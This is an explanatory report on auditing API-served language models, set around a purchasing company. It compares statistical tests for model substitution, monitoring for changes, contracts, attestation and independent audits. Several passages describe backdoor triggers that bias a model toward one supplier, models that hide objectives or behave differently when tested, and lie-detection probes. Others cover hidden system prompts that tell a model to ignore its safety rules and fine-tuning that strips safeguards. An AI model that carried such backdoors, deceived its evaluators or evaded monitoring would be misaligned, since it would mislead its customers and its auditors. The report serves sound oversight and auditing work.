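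Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. Suppose somebody trained the model to favour one supplier whenever a request contained a particular six-digit code. If each of the 3,000 test requests contained a random code, the audit would have only about a 0.3% chance of including the right one. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search for failures.

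A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can train the model further to see whether a harmful ability is still there. Secure arrangements could let auditors run such analyses without being able to copy the weights.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. But they doubt that auditors often need access to the whole development process. Black-box tests are the right place for the purchasing company to start when it checks how the agent handles its orders, but they are weak evidence that the model contains no hidden preference.

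Later experiments show more clearly when deeper access helps. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while the team with only API access did not. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that evaluations provide weaker evidence when models can tell they are being tested, and that this awareness will become harder to detect as models improve. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use internal access to reduce the effect of this awareness. Researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

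To compare the value of access, data and computing power in simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job with different amounts of each. In the first task, the probes estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently a model treats two groups of people. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. If the purchasing company wants to know whether its agent treats small suppliers worse than large ones, more test requests will probably help more than access to the weights.

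For the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different question. Probes given only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they used. They improved when they also had access to the model's numerical scores and internal layers. The audited models were tiny, and a yes-or-no answer contains much less information than a language model's reply. An auditor might therefore notice if a reply discussed the wrong supplier.

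The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations but no access to internal layers. They reached 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and that layer. Access to further layers added very little.

But the probes had been trained only on labelled lies that the model was instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access to the internal layers. For one kind, access to more of the model's internals made detection worse. An auditor therefore couldn't rely on such a probe to detect an unfamiliar kind of deception, even if the provider gave full access to the model.

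## Can tests through the API show which model is answering?

To check the model name an API reports, an auditor can compare the API's replies with those of a model whose identity is certain. Such tests can cost less than a dollar, and some can detect a provider that swaps models for only one request in ten. But the most sensitive tests need the model's weights, which the makers of closed models don't release.

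### What a model name leaves open

The same model name may refer to different models over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared what nine model companies disclose about changes after launch. All nine offered names for specific versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. According to Google's documentation, a general Gemini name "always points to the latest stable model". DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times.

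A customer can avoid such upgrades by requesting a fixed version, if the provider offers one. But Abraham and Bucknall found no company that gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. Nor did any company disclose in its API replies how it had routed a request.

A provider can also serve something other than the version it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the main reasons. Smaller models cost less to run, as do quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits. A provider may also redirect requests when its servers for one model are overloaded. Any of these substitutions is harder to notice if the provider makes it for only some requests. If a substitute costs half as much to run, giving it 10% of the requests lowers the computing bill by 5% and leaves nine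 answers in ten unchanged.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which model is answering, even if no hidden instruction tells it what to say. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could identify at most their model family and developer. They answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

### Faults and changes on record

Several companies have acknowledged faults that users could not have detected from the model's name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. The causes included routing errors that sent requests to wrongly configured servers.

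They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Other changes are deliberate and public but easy to miss. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It listed the change in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have kept using the old name without knowing that a different model was answering.

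### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The simplest test would be to send the same prompt to the API and to a trusted copy of the model and see whether the answers match. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small open models, with both sides set to always choose the most probable word. Across 100 prompts, the answers from the API services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to change the text.

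Auditors therefore compare large numbers of answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test that needs only text. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the API and from the trusted copy. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or word fragment, and calculates

distance = agreement within the copy's answers + agreement within the API's answers − 2 × agreement between the two groups.

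Suppose two answers from the same source agree in 12 of 50 positions on average. If an answer from the API and one from the copy also agree in 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they agree in only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance that large, the test flags the API.

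With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but its power fell to about 75% for closely related Llama models.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) for four Llama models. The test flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity, and each audit cost less than $1. The answers from one Perplexity endpoint differed from the original Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the original model's, but it doesn't show that the provider meant to deceive anyone, since an error in the serving software could have the same effect. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose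 endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the work with any of the tested companies before publishing it.

Mixing in answers from another model weakens the test considerably. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of its 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is how often it wrongly flags an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

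### Ranking each answer

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make the test harder to recognise by using ordinary user requests and sending each one to the API only once. The auditor's own copy of the model answers the same request 100 times, then scores every answer, including the API's, by how far down the copy's list of probable words each chosen word ranked.

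If the API's answer scores higher than 73 of the copy's 100 answers, its rank is 0.73. If the API is running the same model as the copy, its ranks over many requests should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model produces too many ranks in some part of the range, and a standard statistical test measures how uneven they are.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all proportions of substituted answers, from 0% to 100%. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider secretly added a system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. Such prompts affect almost every answer. But a hidden instruction to prefer one supplier might change only answers about suppliers, so a test with general requests would probably miss it.

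The test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models. For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Google's Gemma, it was 0.049, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Failing to detect an 8-bit version is often less serious, because it tends to behave much like the original model. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark tests, the 8-bit version of a large Llama 3 model answered 77.8% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 78.2% for the original. But the 8-bit version of a smaller Llama 3 model solved 15% of a set of maths problems, while the original solved 20%. A company that relies on such a model for calculations should test those calculations directly.

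The ranking test avoided a false alarm that an older test raised on a real service. The Mistral model on Hugging Face's API left out a space at the start of each answer. The older test compares texts position by position, so the missing space shifted everything and the test flagged the endpoint every time. With the space restored, the older test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. The ranking test flagged it in 19% of trials even without the space.

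### How API-TAIL allows for honest differences

Honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, often without documenting these settings. So a test that compares every provider with one reference setup may flag many honest ones.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at TokenRhythm Technologies developed a four-step test for this problem in *API-TAIL*. They reasoned that a serving choice shifts all the answers a little, while occasionally substituting another model produces a few very unusual ones.

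**Scoring each answer.** The auditor's copy of the advertised model reads every answer from the API and calculates how surprising each word is. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of 1/2 scores 0.7 and a word with a probability of 1/1,000 scores 6.9. The answer's overall score is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

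The expected surprisal and the standard deviation describe what the model would typically produce at the same points in the text. If an answer's total surprisal is 85, the expected value is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, z is 3.5.

If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all the answers will look slightly too surprising. The program therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. This removes most of any shift that affects the whole batch.

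**Counting outliers.** The program counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

To set a threshold, the auditor runs the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. For every configuration, the auditor finds the number of outliers that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. For long answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 5 outliers in 200, so the test would flag an endpoint with 6.

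The test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers when it left out the configurations that discourage repetition, and in 3.5% when it included them.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. Based on documentation and a short check, they believed these endpoints served the models they advertised. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics card.

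The 26 endpoints exclude ten that compressed the model to about 4 bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One provider openly adds a system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the customer thinks they are buying.

To measure the test's power, the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from their own copy of the advertised model. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the test had a power of at least 0.69 when 10% of the answers came from a substitute model. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests.

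| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Gemma, power was between 0.89 and 1.00 in all six combinations. All three low results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. In the worst case, doubling the number of requests left the power at zero, and replacing 25% of the answers raised it only to 0.07. The other provider's copy of the same release was much easier to detect, so the difference probably comes from how the two providers serve it.

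An old release costs about as much to run as a new one of the same size, so a dishonest provider would gain little from serving it. But a provider that forgot to update some of its servers would serve a mixture of the two releases, and the test could miss it.

The test also has trouble detecting low rates of substitution because it needs a minimum number of outliers. At a rate of 10%, a batch of 200 contains about 20 substituted answers, and 6 of them have to look unusual. At 1%, it contains about two, too few to exceed the threshold even if both are extreme. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for calculating in advance how many requests an auditor needs to detect a given rate of substitution.

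Mei and colleagues also tested their own adaptations of the two older methods, with the same allowance for honest differences. Both had zero power to detect 10% substitution in the main tests with short answers. The company has an interest in that result, but it fixed the thresholds and comparisons before scoring any of the API answers it had collected. It has not yet tested a provider known to be substituting models.

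### What a flag means

An endpoint that fails such a test may still be honest. The probability that a flag is right also depends on how common substitution is:

share of flags that are right = sP / (sP + (1 − s)F),

where s is the share of endpoints that substitute, P is the test's power and F is its false-alarm rate.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints substitute another model, and the test's power is 0.69. It flags about 34.5 of those 50. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 47.5 of the other 950 endpoints, so only 42% of the flags are correct. With a 0.2% false-alarm rate, it flags only 1.9 of the 950, and about 95% of the flags are correct.

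On long answers from Qwen, API-TAIL had a power of 0.69, and its highest false-alarm rate was 0.2%. On long answers from Gemma, its false-alarm rate was 6.9% for one honest endpoint. If every honest endpoint had that rate, only 43% of flags would be correct, even with perfect power.

A company that buys from an established provider may think the chance of substitution is below 1 in 20. If only 1 in 100 endpoints substitutes another model, a flag is correct 78% of the time when the test has a 0.2% false-alarm rate, but only 12% of the time when the rate is 5%. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With independent monthly tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, an endpoint that serves the advertised model has a 46% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

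Repeating the audit helps if the flag occurred by chance. If an unusual but legitimate provider setting caused it, that setting will probably trigger the test again, so the auditor has to ask the provider about its settings or add them to the legitimate configurations.

A pass is also only partial evidence. In the example where 1 in 20 endpoints substitute another model, an endpoint that passes still has about a 1.6% chance of being one of them. That estimate assumes that the provider uses the other model for 10% of answers and that the test can detect that model.

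### Closed models and their resellers

API-TAIL and the ranking test both require the advertised model's weights. The purchasing company can't run a trusted copy because its provider keeps the weights private, so an auditor needs another source of answers known to come from that model.

Customers can check a model bought through a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the developer's official API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask both services to make a simple choice, such as picking a letter, number or colour. Models have different favourites, so the frequencies of their choices help identify them. The test detected most substitutions among 16 open and closed models. An audit took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs the researchers calculated. For some models, a change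 in settings also triggered a flag even when the reseller served the right model.

Customers who buy access through resellers have good reason to check which model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. The answers from 11 endpoints looked more like those of a different model than the one advertised. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini resembled the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

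In four of the 11 cases, the match was with a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, so cost-cutting doesn't explain every case. Some resellers may have served whatever model they had access to. The identification method is also sometimes wrong. In a controlled trial, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

A match on identity didn't guarantee the same quality either. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were identified as the genuine model, but they scored about 37% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The researchers could not establish the cause. A company that buys through a reseller should therefore test the model's performance on the company's own tasks as well as its identity.

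The purchasing company buys directly from the developer, so the official API is itself the service under suspicion. Comparing it with itself on the same day cannot show which model is behind it. The auditor can detect later changes in the service by saving a sample of answers now and comparing later answers with it, as Gao and colleagues also propose. But if the provider was already serving a substitute when the auditor took the first sample, the later answers will match it and the test will miss the substitution.

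### Watching for changes

Change detection is now cheap enough to run every hour. The table gives the estimated yearly cost of hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | What the API must return | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Word probabilities | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | Text | $67 to $146, depending on the version |

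*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents the cheapest method. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one word fragment in reply and records the probabilities the API reports for the most likely fragments. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so it compares their averages over time. In experiments on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned the probabilities it needs.

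Chauvin and colleagues' newer method, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only text. It looks for "border inputs", short prompts for which two possible first words of the response are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but with a border input, rounding differences can lead to either word. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the model then always produces the same one.

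The auditor finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and collects three more answers to each in every later check.

With only three answers per prompt, an unchanged model can appear to have changed by chance. If two words are equally likely, it will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), and will do so on all five prompts about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵). Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so a monitor that raised an alarm each time this happened would give about nine false alarms a year. On live services, the researchers counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

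Researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including one when Together AI replaced the Mistral model. They also searched 131 inexpensive endpoints and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. The search failed for two endpoints on Amazon's service because the API hid the model's reasoning, which contains its first words. The purchasing company would have the same problem if its provider withheld the reasoning.

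Researchers ran the earlier method, log-probability tracking, for longer, checking 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open models. The researchers usually could not confirm a change or tell whether it came from a new model or from new hardware or software.

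These monitors also send very unusual requests. If a provider routes easy requests to a cheaper model, it may send the letter "x" to a different model from the one that answers a purchase request with ten pages of price lists. The company could add a weekly test with old purchase requests from its own trace. It should first read its contract, because Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent tests.

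If a monitor raises an alarm, the company can rerun its supplier tests to see whether the change affects its orders. It can also ask the provider what happened, but may not get an answer. Of the four companies asked about suspected changes in the log-probability tracking study, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

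## What evidence beyond the API would show more?

If a provider doesn't answer questions about a suspected change, its customer can't learn much more by sending test requests. Stronger evidence has to come from the provider, from an auditor given access by the provider, or from a model that the customer runs itself.

### Contracts, notices and logs

A customer can start by requesting a fixed version of a model and finding out how long it will be available. OpenAI offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, and previews can disappear after about two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Companies that buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version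 have to follow Amazon's or Google's dates instead.

The purchasing company needs the 60 days to test the replacement model. Judging 3,000 test answers at a minute each takes about 50 hours, which fits easily. But if the new model ranks suppliers badly, the company also has to rewrite its prompt and test again.

A published notice period is not a firm guarantee. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months later. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained that this was "without required notice".

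The rest of the service can change even when the version is fixed. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail. Earlier versions of the API already reject unusual temperatures for recent models. A monitor that relies on border inputs needs a temperature of zero, so it no longer works as designed on those models.

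A contract gives the customer a legal claim, but standard terms offer little protection. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, the company had to notify customers only of updates that materially reduced what the service could do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A change that made the model prefer more expensive suppliers would probably not have required notice.

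That agreement did include a warranty that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. A customer who could prove that OpenAI had served a different model from the documented one might have had a claim. But for most claims, the agreement limited compensation to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the purchasing company spent €2,000 a month on the API, the limit would be €24,000, less than half the cost of the €62,000 order. The limit did not apply to wilful misconduct, but that is hard to prove from outside. Customers could also request an independent auditor's report once a year, but it covered OpenAI's security controls, not the behaviour of its models.

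A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. The most useful ones would require the provider to

- announce any change to the weights, hidden instructions, filters or routing,
- report faults that affected the customer's requests, with their dates, and
- disclose from its own logs which version answered a disputed request.

Such clauses cost little beyond lawyers' time, but the provider has to agree to them. It can also report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic's routing errors in 2025 went undetected for weeks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to each customer.

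The logs that providers already offer mostly repeat what a good trace contains. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services as of 22 May 2026. All four report how many tokens (words or word fragments) each request used, including those used for reasoning. When the reasoning itself is hidden, a sudden fall in the number of reasoning tokens may be a sign that something has changed. Some providers also record the region that handled a request, but this shows where the service accepted and routed it, not which machine ran the model.

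### What providers have to document

Providers of closed models often publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model and its safeguards. A system card can contain results that no customer could obtain, such as results from a version without the usual safeguards. But the provider decides what to include. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards often omit details of the methods and sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. A card also describes the version the provider tested, which may not be the one the API serves.

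Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on them. The documentation has to explain what the model can and can't do, and cover details such as its architecture, size, and the type and origin of its training data. This applies even if the customer's system isn't high-risk, so the purchasing company could ask for the documentation of any recent model. But providers may protect their trade secrets, and the article doesn't require them to disclose how they routed a particular request. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

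Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems. It requires the company that builds such a system and the supplier of a component, such as a model, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. A company that makes hiring software could use this to negotiate for logs or deeper test access. Article 25 is one of the postponed rules, so it won't apply before December 2027.

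*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75% had some safety-specific information, but only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy. The researchers measured safety coverage largely by counting keywords, so the share of cards with useful safety information is probably lower. Popular models were no better documented than others.

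They criticise two gaps in particular. Many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested it or when it failed. Cards also rarely disclose which other models influenced the new one. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to rate its answers, and the new model can pick up habits from either. If the purchasing agent's model had learned supplier preferences this way, its card might not name the model it learned them from.

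Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list these influences and the test conditions, along with standard use policies and licences that make the policies binding. Their argument concerns open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. The provider of a closed model can still enforce its rules by suspending accounts, but its customers need the information about training at least as much, because they can't examine the weights. In both cases the developer would write the card, so someone else would have to check it.

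### Attestation by trusted hardware

No document can show which model produced a particular reply. Attestation can come much closer. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates the programs and data inside it, even from the company that operates the machine. In a typical design, it works in three steps:

1. The hardware measures the software, which means that it computes a hash of each program before running it. The measured software then does the same for the model's weights.
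2. The chip signs these hashes with a key that its manufacturer built in. It includes a random number from the client, so the provider can't reuse an old statement.
3. The client's program verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It then sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the provider can't divert them to another machine.

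For an open-weight model, a customer can download the weights and compute the expected hash. The provider of a closed model would have to publish the hash. A customer could then confirm that the weights had not changed, but would not know what they were. If an auditor had tested those weights and signed the same hash, the customer would also know that the answers came from the audited model.

The software around the model needs the same scrutiny. If the hash covers a program that no outsider has read, that program could send some requests to a cheaper model without invalidating the attestation. Cai and colleagues therefore conclude that providers would need to use open-source components.

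A valid attestation is no evidence that a model is safe, because a hash identifies a file without describing what the file does. If somebody trained a model to favour one supplier, attestation would only confirm that the biased model was running. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Ansari rates none of the study's 20 mechanisms, including attestation, as adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

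The protected environment adds a small delay. Cai and colleagues tested this by running a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the environment.

| | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9.2% |
| Time to first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16.2% |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | −15.4% |
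| Tokens per second, 64 requests | 971 | 943 | −2.9% |

A provider with a busy service would need about 3% more hardware to produce the same amount of text. But the measurements date from 2025 and cover one small model on one chip. Larger models run on many chips that must exchange data securely, so their overhead could differ.

The main obstacle to attested inference is that providers have to offer it. Ansari found none in the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or AWS, although Google and AWS already rent out computers with protected environments. Ansari blames the companies' product decisions, not missing technology, and thinks they could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

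Anthropic and Google already sign the reasoning that some of their models return. The signature lets the API recognise its own reasoning when the customer sends it back in a later request. It doesn't show the customer which weights produced the reply.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could establish the same thing without requiring anyone to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. Its computers express the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and produce a short proof that the committed weights satisfy them for a given input and output. The customer's program can check the proof quickly, and the check would almost certainly fail if the provider had used other weights.

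A proof takes far longer to produce than the reply itself. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, needed just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. If the purchasing agent called such a model 20 times per order, the proofs for each order would take about five hours on the same equipment. The leading closed models are probably much larger. Ansari describes the overhead for them as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability" and expects practical systems to need another 5 to 10 years of research. None of the four providers offers such proofs.

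If the provider had to store its replies, a customer might not need a proof of every one and could later demand proofs of 50 picked at random. A provider that used another model for 10% of requests would have a 99.5% chance of failing at least one check (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). At 15 minutes each, the 50 proofs would take 12.5 hours. Random checks would work only if the model had calculated the original replies in exactly the way the proof requires, and they would reveal a substitution only after the orders had gone out.

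Like attestation, a proof would establish which weights ran and nothing about how they were trained or whether they are safe.

### Independent audits with deeper access

Finding out whether a provider's safety claims are true requires examining the model and the company behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for leading AI companies, but they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

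| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions through the API, plus some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
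| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

A few assessments had reached level 1 when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

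Level 2 would help API customers most in the near term. At that level, auditors would repeat some of the provider's own tests, remove the safeguards to see what the model does without them, and check that the deployed model is the one they tested. An auditor who has only API access can't properly repeat the provider's tests or remove the safeguards, and can check the deployed model only with the statistical tests described earlier.

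Even a good audit may not cover what a particular customer uses. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole. For example, auditors might test a provider's best-known model while the purchasing company uses a cheaper variant. The proposed audits focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, security, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. These audits might never test whether the model treats small suppliers fairly, so the company would still have to test that itself.

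Providers have serious reasons to refuse deep access. An auditor could leak trade secrets, and a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without safeguards. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some of the material. If competitors share an auditor, information might also pass from one to another.

Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. Companies considering a merger sometimes let a separate "clean team" study confidential files in an isolated "clean room", and keep that team out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work at the provider's offices or on devices that it monitors, and each could see only part of the material. Contracts could make them liable for leaks.

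These methods reduce the risk of leaks but can also give the provider influence over the audit. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could address only questions agreed in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to run tests that the provider can't see, and to draw adverse conclusions if it refuses access without a good reason.

Trusted hardware could protect both sides, because the provider would not see the tests and the auditors could not copy the weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, an audit of a leading model would have to rely mainly on contracts and supervised access.

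The provider would normally pay, which gives auditors a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that audit firms not depend on a single client, and that, at level 3, the money come from a source other than the provider. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. A $500,000 audit would cost each customer only $50 if a provider split the cost among 10,000 business customers. But one customer could hardly commission such an audit alone, and it couldn't force the provider to cooperate.

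### Running the model oneself

The purchasing company could avoid the API by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It could then hash the weights itself and control every instruction, filter and setting. It could also keep old versions indefinitely, so an investigator could test the exact model that had proposed last year's order. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but its customers can't run those models.

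With its own copy of the model, the company could also install the fast probes that read the model's internal activity, or search the weights for hidden preferences, though it would need specialists for this work. The company couldn't tell from the weights how the developer trained them, so it might find a preference for one supplier without learning where it came from.

The company would also take over the operating costs. Suppose it rents a server with eight graphics cards for $20 an hour, or $14,400 a month. An agent that handles 100 orders a day with 20 model calls each makes about 60,000 calls a month. At one cent per call, an API would cost $600, so the server would be 24 times as expensive, before maintenance. The server would break even at 1.44 million calls a month, if it could handle that many.

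Someone would also have to install security updates, replace any filters that the provider used to run, and check the licence. Chae and colleagues found that Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of their sample, but that the model cards don't mention it. Most of those models have a licence that permits almost any use, so it is unclear whether the policy is binding.

A company that runs its own model may want to train it further on past purchases. Ansari cites research in which further training disabled safeguards the developer had built into a model. Controls outside the model can keep working after such training, so the gate would still hold orders of €50,000 or more.

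Renting is a possible compromise. A hosting company could run the open-weight model in a protected environment, and the purchasing company could check the attested hash against the public weights. The purchaser would pay only for its own calls and would know which model answered them. But it would have to find a host that offers attestation, and it would know no more about the model's training than if it ran the model itself.
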